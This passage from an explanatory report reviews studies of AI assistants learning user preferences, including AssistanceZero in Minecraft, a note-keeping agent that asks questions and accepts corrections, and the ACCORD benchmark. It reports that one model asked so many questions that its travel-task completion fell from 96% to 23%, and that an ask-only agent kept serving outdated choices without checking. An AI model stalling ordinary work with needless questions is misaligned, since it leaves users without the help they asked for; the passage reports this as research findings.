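| Trained to predict the person's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Also trained to copy an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

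The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used in training. Assistants trained with simulated people who acted almost optimally did worst. The best ones trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions. This supports the earlier evidence that a wrong model of how people choose can do more harm than people's mistakes.

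Minecraft is an easy case in other respects. The participants had the plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and their goal never changed. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, a method that would have been hard to adapt to the game.

### Agents that ask, remember and accept corrections

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent and tested it with user preferences that change. The agent keeps written notes about each user. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if it finds none. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent revises the note.

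They tested it on household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, for 40 simulated users, and on shopping for 20 more. The shopping agent had to choose among three products or buy nothing, and many of the products had one hidden flaw that ruled them out. The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without any help. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

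| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the user's preferences changed, the agent that could only ask did worse on household tasks than an agent with no memory. Because of its notes, it was certain what the user wanted, so it stopped asking and kept serving the old favourite. The rule for asking fails in the same way when a designer is overconfident, but here the misplaced confidence came from the agent's own memory.

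Corrections produced most of the improvement in these tests, and adding questions raised the scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. But the tests took place after learning had finished, so they didn't count the many early mistakes that questions had prevented. Preventing mistakes matters more for flights than for drinks, because an agent can take back a can of cola and bring lemonade, but it may not be able to get a refund on a ticket.

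An agent could also guard against outdated certainty by becoming less confident over time. Suppose it has recorded that *w* is certainly 25. If it allows a one-in-five chance that the traveller has changed since then, and treats the three values as equally likely in that case, the £50 question is worth about £5.30 instead of nothing. The agent would then check occasionally, without waiting for a wrong booking.

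*ACCORD* (2026) tests preferences that change or appear during a single task. It has 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks, each with a simulated user and a mixture of four kinds of preference. Some are firm requirements that the user hasn't mentioned, and others are flexible. Some are impossible to meet, such as a business-class upgrade for under $150 when none exists, so the agent has to find out that the user would accept $200. The last kind, triggered preferences, form only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a traveller may not think about checked luggage until they see a fare that includes it.

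Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, satisfied every preference in 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. These are its average scores for each kind of preference in the tasks it completed, where 1 means full satisfaction.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible at first | 0.82 | 0.61 |
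| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent earns some credit even when it fails to meet them. The low scores for triggered preferences show a limit of asking questions. An agent can't elicit a preference the user hasn't formed, so it has to show them options, as with the beginner buying hiking boots. The simulated users made this harder than it might be with real users, because they revealed a triggered preference only if the agent mentioned exactly the right feature.

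The researchers also told the models to consider, before every step, whether they were unsure of the user's preferences, but this did not consistently improve results. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it finished only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%, while the stronger models mostly behaved as before. All five are well behind current models, which may follow such an instruction better. But the instruction leaves out most of what the rule for asking needs, because it has the agent look for uncertainty without weighing the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking.
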